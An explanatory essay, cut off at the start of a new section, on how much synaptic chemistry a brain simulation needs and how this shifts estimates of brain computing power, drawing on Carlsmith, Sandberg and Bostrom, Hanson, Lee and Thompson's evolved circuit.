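# Synaptic chemistry and the computing power needed to simulate a brain

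## What a synapse does and how brain compute is estimated

The human brain contains around 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another across small junctions called synapses. Each synapse contains complex chemical machinery. Simulating every reaction in every synapse of a brain would take vastly more computing power than simulating only the signals between neurons, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of the chemistry a simulation needs. Some think most of it just keeps the cell alive, so a simulation can leave it out. Others think the molecules do part of the brain's computing. A third group accepts that the chemistry matters but expects that a few equations needing little computing power can capture its effects.

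*Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists published estimates of a brain's computing power from 1e12 to 1e28 operations per second. (1e12 is a one followed by twelve zeros; each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.) This spread matters because forecasters have used such figures to judge when computers might match people. It has not narrowed despite this interest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still described the question of which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs as central and unresolved.

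### From spike to synaptic weight

A neuron has a cell body, a branching set of dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell. This difference produces a voltage across the membrane, typically about −70 millivolts at rest, and incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold near −55 millivolts, ion channels open, ions rush in and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its many endings, where the synapses are.

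At the synapse the signal changes from electrical to chemical and back. The spike opens calcium channels in the axon ending. The calcium that flows in can cause vesicles, small sacs full of neurotransmitter, to merge with the cell membrane and release their contents into a gap about 20 nanometres wide. The neurotransmitter diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which opens ion channels and moves the neuron's voltage a little towards its threshold or away from it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Most estimates of brain compute count these events.

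Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron. Modellers usually summarise the expected effect of a spike in a single number, the synaptic weight, which is positive if the spike makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire and negative if it makes firing less likely. Weights change with activity. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and think they underlie learning. Some fade within a few seconds, and others last far longer. Experience can also alter how readily a synapse changes, as well as the electrical properties of the whole neuron.

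A weight therefore describes a synapse at one moment. Two synapses with equal weights today may respond differently to the same experience tomorrow because they differ in some internal variable, a quantity inside the synapse or cell that affects later behaviour but does not show in the current weight. Much of the argument over synaptic chemistry is about how many such variables there are and how much they matter.

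### The molecules at a synapse

Synaptic chemistry means the proteins, ions and reactions in and around a synapse, including those that maintain it. Biologists commonly sort the proteins by function. The release machinery is on the sending side and consists of calcium channels, proteins that hold vesicles ready at the membrane, and proteins that fuse the vesicles with it. The receptors are on the receiving side. Some receptors are ion channels and act within milliseconds, while others set off a chain of reactions inside the cell, with effects that start slowly and can last for minutes.

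A mesh of scaffold proteins beneath the receptors anchors them opposite the release sites. Signalling enzymes in and around this mesh produce much of the synapse's plasticity. Many of them add phosphate groups to other proteins or remove them, which changes how many receptors the synapse holds and how readily each one opens. The remaining proteins maintain the synapse. They pump ions back across the membrane, clear used neurotransmitter, refill vesicles, supply energy, and build, deliver and break down the other proteins, all of which wear out.

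Surveys of synaptic tissue have identified well over a thousand different proteins. The total depends on the tissue and on how strictly one defines a synaptic protein, and any one synapse may contain only some of them.

These groups overlap, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle by examining the synapse. A pump that removes calcium from an axon ending protects the cell from damage. It also sets how long the calcium signal lasts, which affects how the synapse responds to a second spike soon after the first. Carlsmith leaves open what the machinery does: some of it may serve plasticity, some may only hold a single weight steady ("itself a substantive task"), and some may take part in moment-to-moment signalling.

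### The basic estimate

Researchers in this field usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. An estimate of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is a claim that a computer with that speed, the right software, and enough memory and internal bandwidth could do what the brain does, whether or not neurons do arithmetic.

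The most common estimate multiplies three quantities:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike through synapse

Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 1e14 to 1e15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. For the average firing rate, he uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, while several earlier authors assumed as many as 100. Neurons can fire that fast, but recordings in living animals mostly show rates below 10 per second, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gives the most weight to an argument from energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that its neurons can average only 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.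 Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.

Carlsmith's lowest figure for the computation per event is one FLOP, because the simplest model of a synapse only adds its weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A spike either arrives or does not, so no multiplication is needed. The highest figure is 100 FLOPs, which covers the 40 that Sarpeshkar (2010) allotted to the rise and decay of a synaptic current over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for processes nobody yet understands. Multiplying the factors gives 1e13 FLOP/s at the low end (1e14 × 0.1 × 1) and 1e17 at the high end (1e15 × 1 × 100).

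This estimate counts no computation for a synapse when no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every tick of a clock. With a tick of one millisecond, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, or 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. Because a synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, this takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as updating it only when a spike arrives, assuming the same number of FLOPs per update. The choice of method is partly a programming decision. A simulation published by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009 updated its neurons at every tick and its synapses only when spikes arrived. But the choice also depends on chemistry. A simulation can safely skip the time between spikes if nothing important happens at the synapse then, or if a formula can give the result when the next spike arrives.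 If reactions continue between spikes in ways that no such formula captures, the simulation has to keep computing them.

Synaptic transmission is only one part of the bill. Carlsmith writes the total as

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

Besides transmission, standard neuron signalling includes determining whether each neuron fires. This can still take substantial compute even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation normally has to update each neuron's voltage at every time step. A simplified set of equations by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description that tracks the separate ion currents, takes 120 FLOPs per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about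 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing, the same range as for transmission, and allows no more than that for learning. He guesses that the remaining mechanisms, such as slow chemical signals that spread through the tissue, add little.

The overall range is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10 per cent. These are a philosopher's judgements after talks with more than 30 experts. Several of the experts leaned towards higher figures, and Carlsmith warns that the choice of experts may have favoured lower ones. The estimates are also of how much compute would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one across the same river,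 when a better design might need fewer.

### Estimates at finer levels of detail

Spike counting fixes in advance the level of detail, meaning the finest structures that the simulation represents. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) examined the proposal to scan a particular brain and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. It considered eleven possible levels of detail rather than one, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions, and estimated the processing power needed for eight of them.

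| Level of detail | What the simulation adds | Items | FLOPs per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Spiking network | Spikes of single neurons, changing states of synapses | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion currents and channel states within each cell | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
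| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and small molecules | 1e18 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 1e19 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
| States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 1e20 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 1e21 | 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | Position and random behaviour of each molecule | 1e25 | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

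Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The proteome row, for instance, is based on a thousand kinds of protein and small molecule in each of 1e16 compartments, and the thousand is a round number assumed for the calculation. Carlsmith judges the whole table very rough and doubts the spiking-network entry in particular, because it does not fit the method behind the other rows. With 1e15 connections, ten FLOPs and a thousand steps per second, that method gives 1e19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. Other estimates for molecular detail differ from these and from one another. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project, said in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s, about thirteen orders of magnitude below the last row of the table. Even the conversion into common units is uncertain.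 An estimate by Thagard (2002), who treated the brain's proteins as its processors, appears as 1e21 calculations per second in Carlsmith's review and as 1e23 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's.

The compute required rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Twelve of these come from the larger number of items and three from the extra work per item. The other thirteen come from more frequent updates, because following the motion of single molecules takes a million billion updates a second. A simulation that tracked the concentration of every kind of protein, but not the paths of individual molecules, would fall in the proteome row at 1e26, seventeen orders of magnitude less than the last row. The figure of 1e43 therefore applies only to the most literal meaning of "simulating the chemistry".

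Few people who have considered the question think a simulation must go that far. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lies between a spiking network and the metabolome, which would take 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two participants expected coarser models to be enough, and two others thought the states or locations of protein complexes might be needed, at least in the first emulations. The sample was small, and people who attend a workshop on emulating brains probably think it is feasible. Even so, the consensus range spans seven orders of magnitude, and its upper part includes a good deal of chemistry.

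### Irrelevant to what?

A detail is functionally irrelevant if a model can omit it, or replace it with a constant or simple noise, and still reproduce the behaviour of interest within a stated tolerance. For example, a brain would soon die if its ion pumps stopped, but a simulation can leave the pumps out and treat the ion concentrations as fixed numbers if the pumps work steadily. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to software that imitates an old computer by reproducing its memory contents and processor operations but not the voltages in its circuits.

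In physics, a shortcut like this can work when a system's small, fast parts and its large, slow parts differ enough in scale, because the behaviour of the large parts can then become insensitive to the details of the small ones. For example, a model of a laser's light as a whole can be accurate without following each atom. The shortcut fails for turbulent water, where small eddies keep altering the large flow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the synapse may be one place in the brain where such a separation occurs. If so, a simplified model of how the chemistry affects signals and synaptic strengths could replace a model of the chemistry itself. They present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

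Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original brain under the same noise. No model could match the brain at every moment for long, even with the same inputs and starting state. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error soon produces a different sequence of spikes. Two runs of the real brain from the same starting state would diverge in the same way if the random noise differed.

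The behaviour of interest depends on the goal, and two goals recur in the literature. Under the task-performance standard, a model succeeds if it can do what a typical human brain can do, by whatever internal means. Carlsmith uses this standard and gives the example of reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The standard also covers learning, since a brain can acquire new skills. The individual-emulation standard requires a model to reproduce one particular brain, including its memories and how it changes over time.

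Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

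A detail of synaptic chemistry can matter for emulating a particular person but not for matching human task performance. Suppose that each synapse contains, besides its weight, a chemical record of how firmly that weight is set, so that some memories resist overwriting and others fade. A system built to match human performance needs some way to protect old knowledge while it learns, but any workable method will do. A copy of a particular person needs the settings from that person's synapses. Without them, it might wake with the right memories and then forget the wrong ones over the following months. Evidence that a copy of a typical person succeeds without some detail would also show that the detail is unnecessary for task performance, because the copy could do what the person can do.

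The workshop participants had individual brains in mind, which may partly explain why their figures are higher than Carlsmith's. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least a spiking network. He expected to need the metabolome or a finer level to include everything that ion channels, relay molecules inside the cell and changes in proteins contribute to computation.

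### Lowering an estimate and defending one

Whether ignoring synaptic chemistry lowers the estimate of the computing power needed for a brain depends on the starting estimate. If a spiking network turns out to be enough, estimates based on molecular simulation would fall from 1e25, 1e26 or 1e43 FLOP/s to about 1e18, a drop of up to 25 orders of magnitude.

An estimate that starts by counting spikes gets no such reduction, because Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s never included a protein-by-protein simulation. If the chemistry proved irrelevant, there would be one less reason to think the range too low. The margin for unknown processes within the allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike might also shrink, but the top of the range would barely change, since the budget for firing reaches 1e17 on its own. Estimates that scale up from a working imitation of one part of the brain depend even less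 on synaptic chemistry. Hans Moravec estimated the retina's work at 1e9 calculations per second and scaled that up to 1e14 for the whole brain, without considering what happens inside a synapse.

How far the estimate drops from the molecular figures also depends on what else a simulation must include. The lower rows of Sandberg and Bostrom's table include chemistry throughout the neuron, in its dendrites and cell body as well as at its synapses. Someone could accept that a simulation can leave out synaptic chemistry and still think it must model the electrical behaviour of the dendrites in detail. The estimate would then be the one for the electrophysiology level, 1e22 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the figure for a spiking network and 100,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

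## The view that most synaptic chemistry is upkeep

Much of what a neuron does is upkeep that a liver cell also does, such as taking up fuel, repairing its membrane and replacing worn-out proteins. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, has long argued that most of a neuron's complexity serves this upkeep rather than information processing. Kurzweil (2006) wrote of the brain as a whole that "the apparent complexity is much greater than the actual complexity". If that is true of synapses, a simulation can leave out nearly all their chemistry or replace it with fixed numbers, and the computation for each spike through a synapse stays within the 1 to 100 FLOPs that Carlsmith allows.

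Upkeep uses a good part of the brain's energy. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins and fats, take 40 per cent of the energy used by the whole brain and 25 per cent of that used by the grey matter of the cortex. The second figure comes from a 2012 energy budget by Howarth and colleagues, who assumed that housekeeping takes a third as much energy as neuronal signalling and did not measure it. Energy use is also an uncertain guide to whether a reaction is only upkeep, since a reaction that uses very little energy could still carry information. People who hold the upkeep view therefore rely mostly on arguments about what kind of system a brain is.

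### Hanson's decoupling argument

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about brain emulation, made such an argument in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering Timothy Lee, a technology writer who saw no reason to think anyone would ever copy a brain in software.

Hanson starts from the signal processor, a device built to maintain a particular relation between certain inputs and outputs. For example, a hearing aid's output should depend in a set way on the sound that reaches its microphone. Every known signal processor has far more degrees of freedom, or quantities that can vary independently, than its signals have. The hearing aid contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and speed, while the signal at any point in the circuit may be a single voltage. If the motion of the atoms could easily change that voltage,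 the output would depend on the atoms as well as on the sound, and the device would not work. A signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely decoupled, or shielded, from everything else inside it.

Hanson expects brains to have this shielding too, because evolution has selected them for how well they process signals. He rejects Lee's comparison between simulating a brain and forecasting the weather because the weather is not a product of selection. He concludes that copying a brain only requires finding the important signals in each part and learning how that part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

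In symbols, let *s* stand for the signals inside some part of the brain, *u* for its inputs and *x* for everything else about its physical state. The laws of physics determine the next value of the signals from all three:

next *s* = F(*s*, *u*, *x*)

Decoupling means that *x* can vary over its normal range with hardly any effect on the result, so a much smaller function G(*s*, *u*) can replace F. Hanson allows one exception, for signal processors that let in physical noise because they use randomness. In that case almost any source of noise will do, so a simulation can add random numbers to G.

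Digital computers show how large the saving can be. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Carlsmith points out that someone who did not know how the chip worked and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its power at 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s it can perform. He also describes a simulation that followed every transistor in the 6502, a simple processor with a clock speed of about 1 MHz. The simulation ran at 1 kHz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 GHz, so the computer took about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the chip. Even that simulation was greatly simplified, because it did not model the atoms in each transistor.

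Hanson's argument does not establish which quantities belong in *s*. He is confident that the brain has vastly fewer signal dimensions than physical ones, but writes that nobody knows how many signal dimensions it has. Even a simulation that tracked the concentration of every protein, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take 1e26 FLOP/s, would ignore almost all of the brain's physical degrees of freedom. Someone who believes that each synapse computes with a dozen kinds of protein can therefore accept the whole argument and count those proteins' states as signals.

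Hanson needs evidence about brain cells in particular to conclude that most of their chemistry is upkeep, and he gives some in another Overcoming Bias post, *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* A model of a brain cell has to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out, but it can omit most of the machinery that lets the cell reproduce or defend itself. Cells seem to do something fairly simple for the brain in the parts that researchers have been able to emulate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing. Most cells in other organs also do something simple for the body, so Hanson infers that most brain cells probably do too. The comparison with other organs is the weaker evidence, because the brain's main job, unlike the liver's, is handling information.

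Bryan Caplan, another economist, accused Hanson of mistaking a metaphor for a fact. A mind may be like a computer in some ways, he argued, but it does not follow that one can upload it. Hanson replied in *Theories vs. Metaphors*, also on Overcoming Bias, that the mind is literally a signal processing system. Writing on Econlib (2012), Caplan answered that Hanson uses the term too broadly for it to imply anything, since it covers even rocks, which "process" signals about distant objects by warming and cooling. This does not damage the 2011 argument, which is about systems that a designer or natural selection has shaped to maintain a particular relation between inputs and outputs, because nothing shaped a rock to respond to sunlight. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply made a more serious point. Selection may make the brain a purer signal processor over time but never a pure one, because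 the brain has other functions and because evolution can reach only some designs from where it starts. The remaining impurities might be essential to how the brain works.

### What implants, blows and drugs show

Hanson supports his argument with everyday observations, such as the roughly 200,000 people who had artificial ears, or cochlear implants, when he wrote. These implants convert sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve without simulating the tissue of the ear. Hanson expects that a person with one natural and one artificial ear could tell them apart, but the artificial one still does most of the same practical jobs. This is good evidence that a device can replace a sense organ by roughly reproducing its signals. It is much weaker evidence about synaptic chemistry, because the brain still interprets the pulses using living synapses that have all their molecules at work,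 and those synapses may make up for the crudeness of the implant.

Hanson expected artificial eyes to provide the same proof soon, but eight years later they had not. In an interview with Carlsmith, Markus Meister, a biologist at Caltech who studies the retina, said that 30 years of work on retinal implants had achieved very little (notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, 2019). People with the implants were functionally blind and could recognise a letter only if it filled their whole field of view. Meister attributed this to the electrodes rather than to hidden complexity in the retina. The electrodes stimulated many fibres of the optic nerve at once, and nobody knew in advance which ones. He said researchers in the field generally agreed that they could compute the right spikes if they could connect to the fibres one by one. The failure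 of Hanson's forecast therefore counts for little against his argument.

A blow to the side of the head jolts the whole brain, yet people usually keep nearly the same abilities afterwards. Hanson takes this as a sign that the brain's signals do not depend on most of its physical state. It is reasonable evidence against needing to simulate the finest levels of detail, since a computation that needed molecules to be in exact positions would not survive a knock, or even the constant jostling caused by body heat. But a moderate knock probably leaves each synapse with about the same number of receptors and its enzymes in about the same chemical state, so it does not test whether those features matter.

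Drugs bear more directly on the question because many of them interfere with neurotransmitters. Hanson observes that at moderate doses people can still do most of what most jobs require, so the brain can tolerate some change in the chemicals that carry its signals. Yet people on drugs do feel and act differently, so the chemical change does affect what the brain does. A drug also affects many synapses in much the same way, which leaves most of the differences between synapses in place. If memories depend on those differences, we can learn little from everyday experience with drugs about how precisely a simulation has to reproduce them.

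Hanson's goal makes these gaps less serious for him than for others. He wants to show that emulations could replace people in most of the economy, and he thinks the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be good enough for that. This requirement is looser than the task-performance standard, and much looser than the individual-emulation standard. His examples cover only a few hours or days of brain function, except for the implants, which leave the brain's own synapses alone, so none of them can show whether small errors in a model of learning would build up over years.

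### The signalling bottleneck

Another argument for leaving out chemistry is that a neuron influences other cells through the signals it sends them, so a process inside the neuron can matter to a task only if it changes those signals. The signals include neurotransmitters, chemicals that spread more widely, and electrical currents that pass directly between cells. This argument does not depend on how well evolution shielded the brain's signals. Carlsmith credits it to Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith builds his main method on this idea. If a model responds to incoming signals with the same signals the cell would send, it can take the cell's place no matter what else it omits, and a set of such models for all the relevant cells can perform the brain's tasks.

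Such a model can leave out upkeep that never falters, like ion pumping. It needs to include the energy supply from a synapse's mitochondria only if shortages sometimes weaken transmission. Even then, one number for the available energy might be enough.

The principle is hard to dispute, but it rules out less chemistry than it may seem to. The signals a cell sends next month matter as much as those it sends in the next second, so the model must also include the effect of every internal variable involved in learning.

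The bottleneck also doesn't limit how much computing goes on between a cell's inputs and its outputs. Some of Carlsmith's experts thought it might, because a neuron receives and sends only a limited number of bits, which suggests a fairly simple mapping from input to output. Carlsmith estimates the input by supposing that a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and that each receives one spike a second, timed to the nearest millisecond. Picking out one millisecond in a second takes about 10 bits, so the neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. For the output, he uses 10 bits per second as an illustration. Meister's estimate for a whole person is not much higher, at 10 to 40 bits per second for activities such as typing, speaking and playing the piano.

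Carlsmith's counterexample is RSA-240, a 240-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers published it as a challenge to find the primes. Writing the number down takes about 800 bits, which by Carlsmith's estimate is less than one neuron receives as input in a tenth of a second, and writing down the two primes takes no more. Finding them took about as much work as one 2.1 GHz processor core would do in 900 years, or roughly 6e19 clock cycles.

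The example works because bits measure how many different messages are possible, not how many steps it takes to compute an answer. A device that receives *n* bits can face 2^*n* inputs, so a table of the right outputs would have 2^*n* rows. With 10 bits the table has 1,024 rows and looking up the answer is easy, but with 800 bits it has about 7e240 rows, far too many to store anywhere. The device then has to calculate its answer, and the amount of work depends on the problem. Adding two 400-bit numbers also involves 800 bits of input but takes only a few hundred simple steps.

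Neurons do not seem to be factoring large numbers, and Carlsmith suspects that the argument from limited bits may still be good if someone can make it precise. Meister accepts that some tasks require a great deal of computing for very few bits, but sees no positive evidence that the tasks people perform are among them. That judgement could be correct, but the bit counts alone do not establish it.

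### Simple parts and the burden of proof

The physical make-up of a synapse might instead limit how much it can compute. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who was at Google DeepMind when he spoke to Carlsmith, takes this view. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), he would find it very strange if a spike through synapse needed thousands of FLOPs, partly because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms that could compute, and each is somewhat random. He does not think synapses are trivial, since a synapse might adjust its effect according to recent spikes, ion concentrations and the mix of other chemicals present, and so behave like a small machine with dozens of possible states. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse. With Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e15 such events per second, this comes to 1e14 to 1e17 FLOP/s.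 Despite his views on life support, Kurzweil has sometimes allowed more. His 2005 upper estimate for simulating a personality, 1e19 calculations per second, assumed a thousand calculations per event, though he meant these to cover interactions in the dendrites and not synaptic chemistry.

Marblestone also gives an evolutionary reason for expecting simple parts. Early synapses probably did simple jobs, such as moving one part of a jellyfish when some dopamine arrived. Genes build such components from fairly simple instructions, and evolution could reuse them in new places only if they worked reliably "without every molecule mattering". He finds some support in a small circuit in the crab's stomach, where the molecular machinery seems to keep the circuit working rather than do its moment-to-moment computing. But Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed computer models of neurons, told Carlsmith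 that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. Both could be right, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to add to synapses that may have started simple.

With so little direct evidence, conclusions depend heavily on starting assumptions. Meister starts with the simplest explanation of what he observes and adds complexity only when the evidence requires it. He grants that the brain might in theory compute with circuits of proteins, but asks whether there is any compelling reason to think it does. He says other neuroscientists imagine the most complicated way something could work and then assume that nature does it that way. Meister's approach has worked well in the retina, where simple neuron models predict much of the output.

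Assuming that synaptic chemistry is mostly upkeep until evidence shows otherwise works less well when instruments cannot detect the complexity that would count against that view. Marblestone himself raises this problem, saying that once researchers can watch individual molecules at synapses, they might see faster changes of state or more complicated logic than present theories include. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that his own estimates rest on some basic confusion. The lack of evidence for chemical computing is therefore a reason to doubt it, but a weaker one than if neuroscientists had been able to look properly.

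The intricacy of the chemistry, including the number of proteins involved, is also not good evidence that a synapse does a lot of computing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, warns that people easily confuse complexity with not knowing what is going on. The compiled code of a program that learns to play chess would look like an inscrutable mess to someone who had never heard of chess, but a programmer who knows the game and the method could write the program in a few days. Byrnes suggests that a chain of protein reactions might likewise do something as simple as adding one to a counter or setting a long-term memory trace under certain conditions. However, these functions are not upkeep. If his examples are typical, a simulation could replace the chemistry with a few lines of code but could not leave it out.

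### Lee's objections

In the post that Hanson was answering, Lee explained why software can imitate an old computer. The computer's designers wrote a specification of which details of its operation mattered, and the software has to reproduce only those. Modelling the machine's physics in detail would take far more computing power than anyone has. No one wrote a specification for the brain, so whoever simulates it has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected small errors from these guesses to grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the simulation of the whole brain went badly wrong.

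The comparison with forecasting is only partly fair. A weather model cannot predict where it will rain in a month, but it can still produce realistic weather, and an emulation needs only to behave as the original brain might have behaved. Brains also have to cope with constant internal noise. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg's argument that a brain whose functioning was sensitive to microscopic properties would behave erratically. Errors that resemble a little extra noise should therefore do no great harm. Consistent errors are more dangerous because their effects could build up throughout the simulation, for example if a model made every synapse slightly too easy to strengthen.

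The lack of a specification is a bigger problem. Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, told Carlsmith that digital computers are fast and reliable because they ignore most of what is physically happening in them. Engineers chose to make transistors depend only on whether the voltage is above or below a threshold, but nobody made such a choice for the synapse. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee added that natural selection does not select for systems that are easy to describe mathematically, so brains probably have at least some features that computers cannot simulate efficiently.

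Hanson's argument requires only that evolution favours reliable signals, which it surely does. A cell could make a few signals reliable by shielding them from the rest of the cell, but it might instead have many reactions that constantly correct one another. Its output would then be reliable even though no small set of quantities determines it. Experiments are needed to find out which way synapses are built.

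Lee also objected to the example of the artificial ear. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, he wrote, and had built microphones long before they built implants. They worked out what an ear is for and achieved the same thing by other means, rather than scanning a natural ear and copying it. Since nobody understands the brain's functions in comparable detail, the success of the implants does not show that the same can be done for the brain. Lee also thought that Hanson had changed his position. In an earlier interview, Hanson had seemed to say that one could scan a brain and run the copy without understanding it, but now he wanted to identify its key signals first.

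Hanson replied, in an addition to his Overcoming Bias post, that one needs to understand each type of brain cell as a signal processor but not how the brain as a whole works, and that good models already existed for some types. This makes the task smaller and resolves the apparent contradiction, but the specification is still missing, because someone has to decide which features of a cell the model must reproduce. An artificial ear can be tested by whether the person can hear, but there is often no such test for a neuron deep in the brain. Meister said that when one records spikes in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, one does not know which of their features matter to what the system is doing and which are accidents.

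Lee used proteins as an example to show that knowing the parts of a system does not always let one predict the whole. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew a great deal about the chains and the forces between their parts, but Lee thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape from the sequence within our lifetimes. He noted that computer scientists believed the general problem to be NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A reader pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and that typical ones may be much easier, and Lee accepted the correction.

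This example has become much less convincing. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from known structures and from the sequences of related proteins how to predict a chain's finished shape, without solving the NP-hard problem or simulating the physics of folding step by step. This weakens Lee's general point, because it shows that a model can sometimes get the large-scale result right without modelling the small-scale events.

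But simulating a synapse requires knowing much more than the shapes of its proteins. AlphaFold does not predict how many copies of a protein a synapse contains, how quickly they react, or how thousands of kinds of protein change together after a burst of spikes. Lee had described simulating protein interactions inside a cell as even harder than folding, and AlphaFold did not solve that harder problem. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of measured structures. De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is still no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of input across its synapses, so a similar system for neurons would lack the data it needed.

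### An evolved circuit that used stray effects

Lee and Hanson disagree about what evolution tends to produce, and an experiment with electronic circuits offers a partial test. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes using artificial evolution to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections can be rearranged by software. A program generated candidate designs, loaded each one onto a real chip, measured how well it worked, and based the next round of designs on the better ones. The circuit had to tell two tones apart using no more than a 10 by 10 block of cells.

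The final circuit worked, but not in the way an engineer would have designed it. Thompson could hold the output of many of the hundred cells constant without harming its performance. Some other cells had no connection through which they could influence the working part of the circuit, yet performance suffered when he fixed their outputs. They must have acted on the rest through some physical effect that the wiring diagram doesn't show. A simulation based only on the diagram, treating the chip as an ordinary digital device, would have left out something the circuit needed.

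This circuit is a clear counterexample to the idea that anything selected to process signals must shield them from the rest of its physics. Evolution selected whatever worked on one particular chip, so the circuit depended on that chip. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, an article in an electronics magazine, moving the circuit to another part of the same chip could make it work worse, and Thompson predicted the same for another chip of the same type. With some engineering allowances, according to the article, evolution could produce circuits that work across different chips and conditions.

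Brains evolved under conditions more like these. A gene that shapes synapses has to work in millions of bodies that differ in their other genes, diet and history of illness. Natural selection would tend to remove a design that worked only when some stray chemical effect was just right. It could still favor designs that rely on conditions found in every healthy brain, such as a temperature near 37 degrees, but a simulation can represent a constant condition with a fixed number. Thompson's circuit is therefore weaker evidence against Hanson than it first appears, at least for the inherited design of the synapse.

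Learning is different because it adjusts the synapses of one brain while that brain is running, much as Thompson's program adjusted a circuit on one chip, and its results never have to work in any other brain. If a synapse has a chemical peculiarity that lasts for years, learning may come to depend on it or compensate for it. A copy of a particular person that reproduced the synaptic weights but replaced the peculiarity with an average value might not work properly, like Thompson's circuit on a different chip.

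## The view that synaptic chemistry computes

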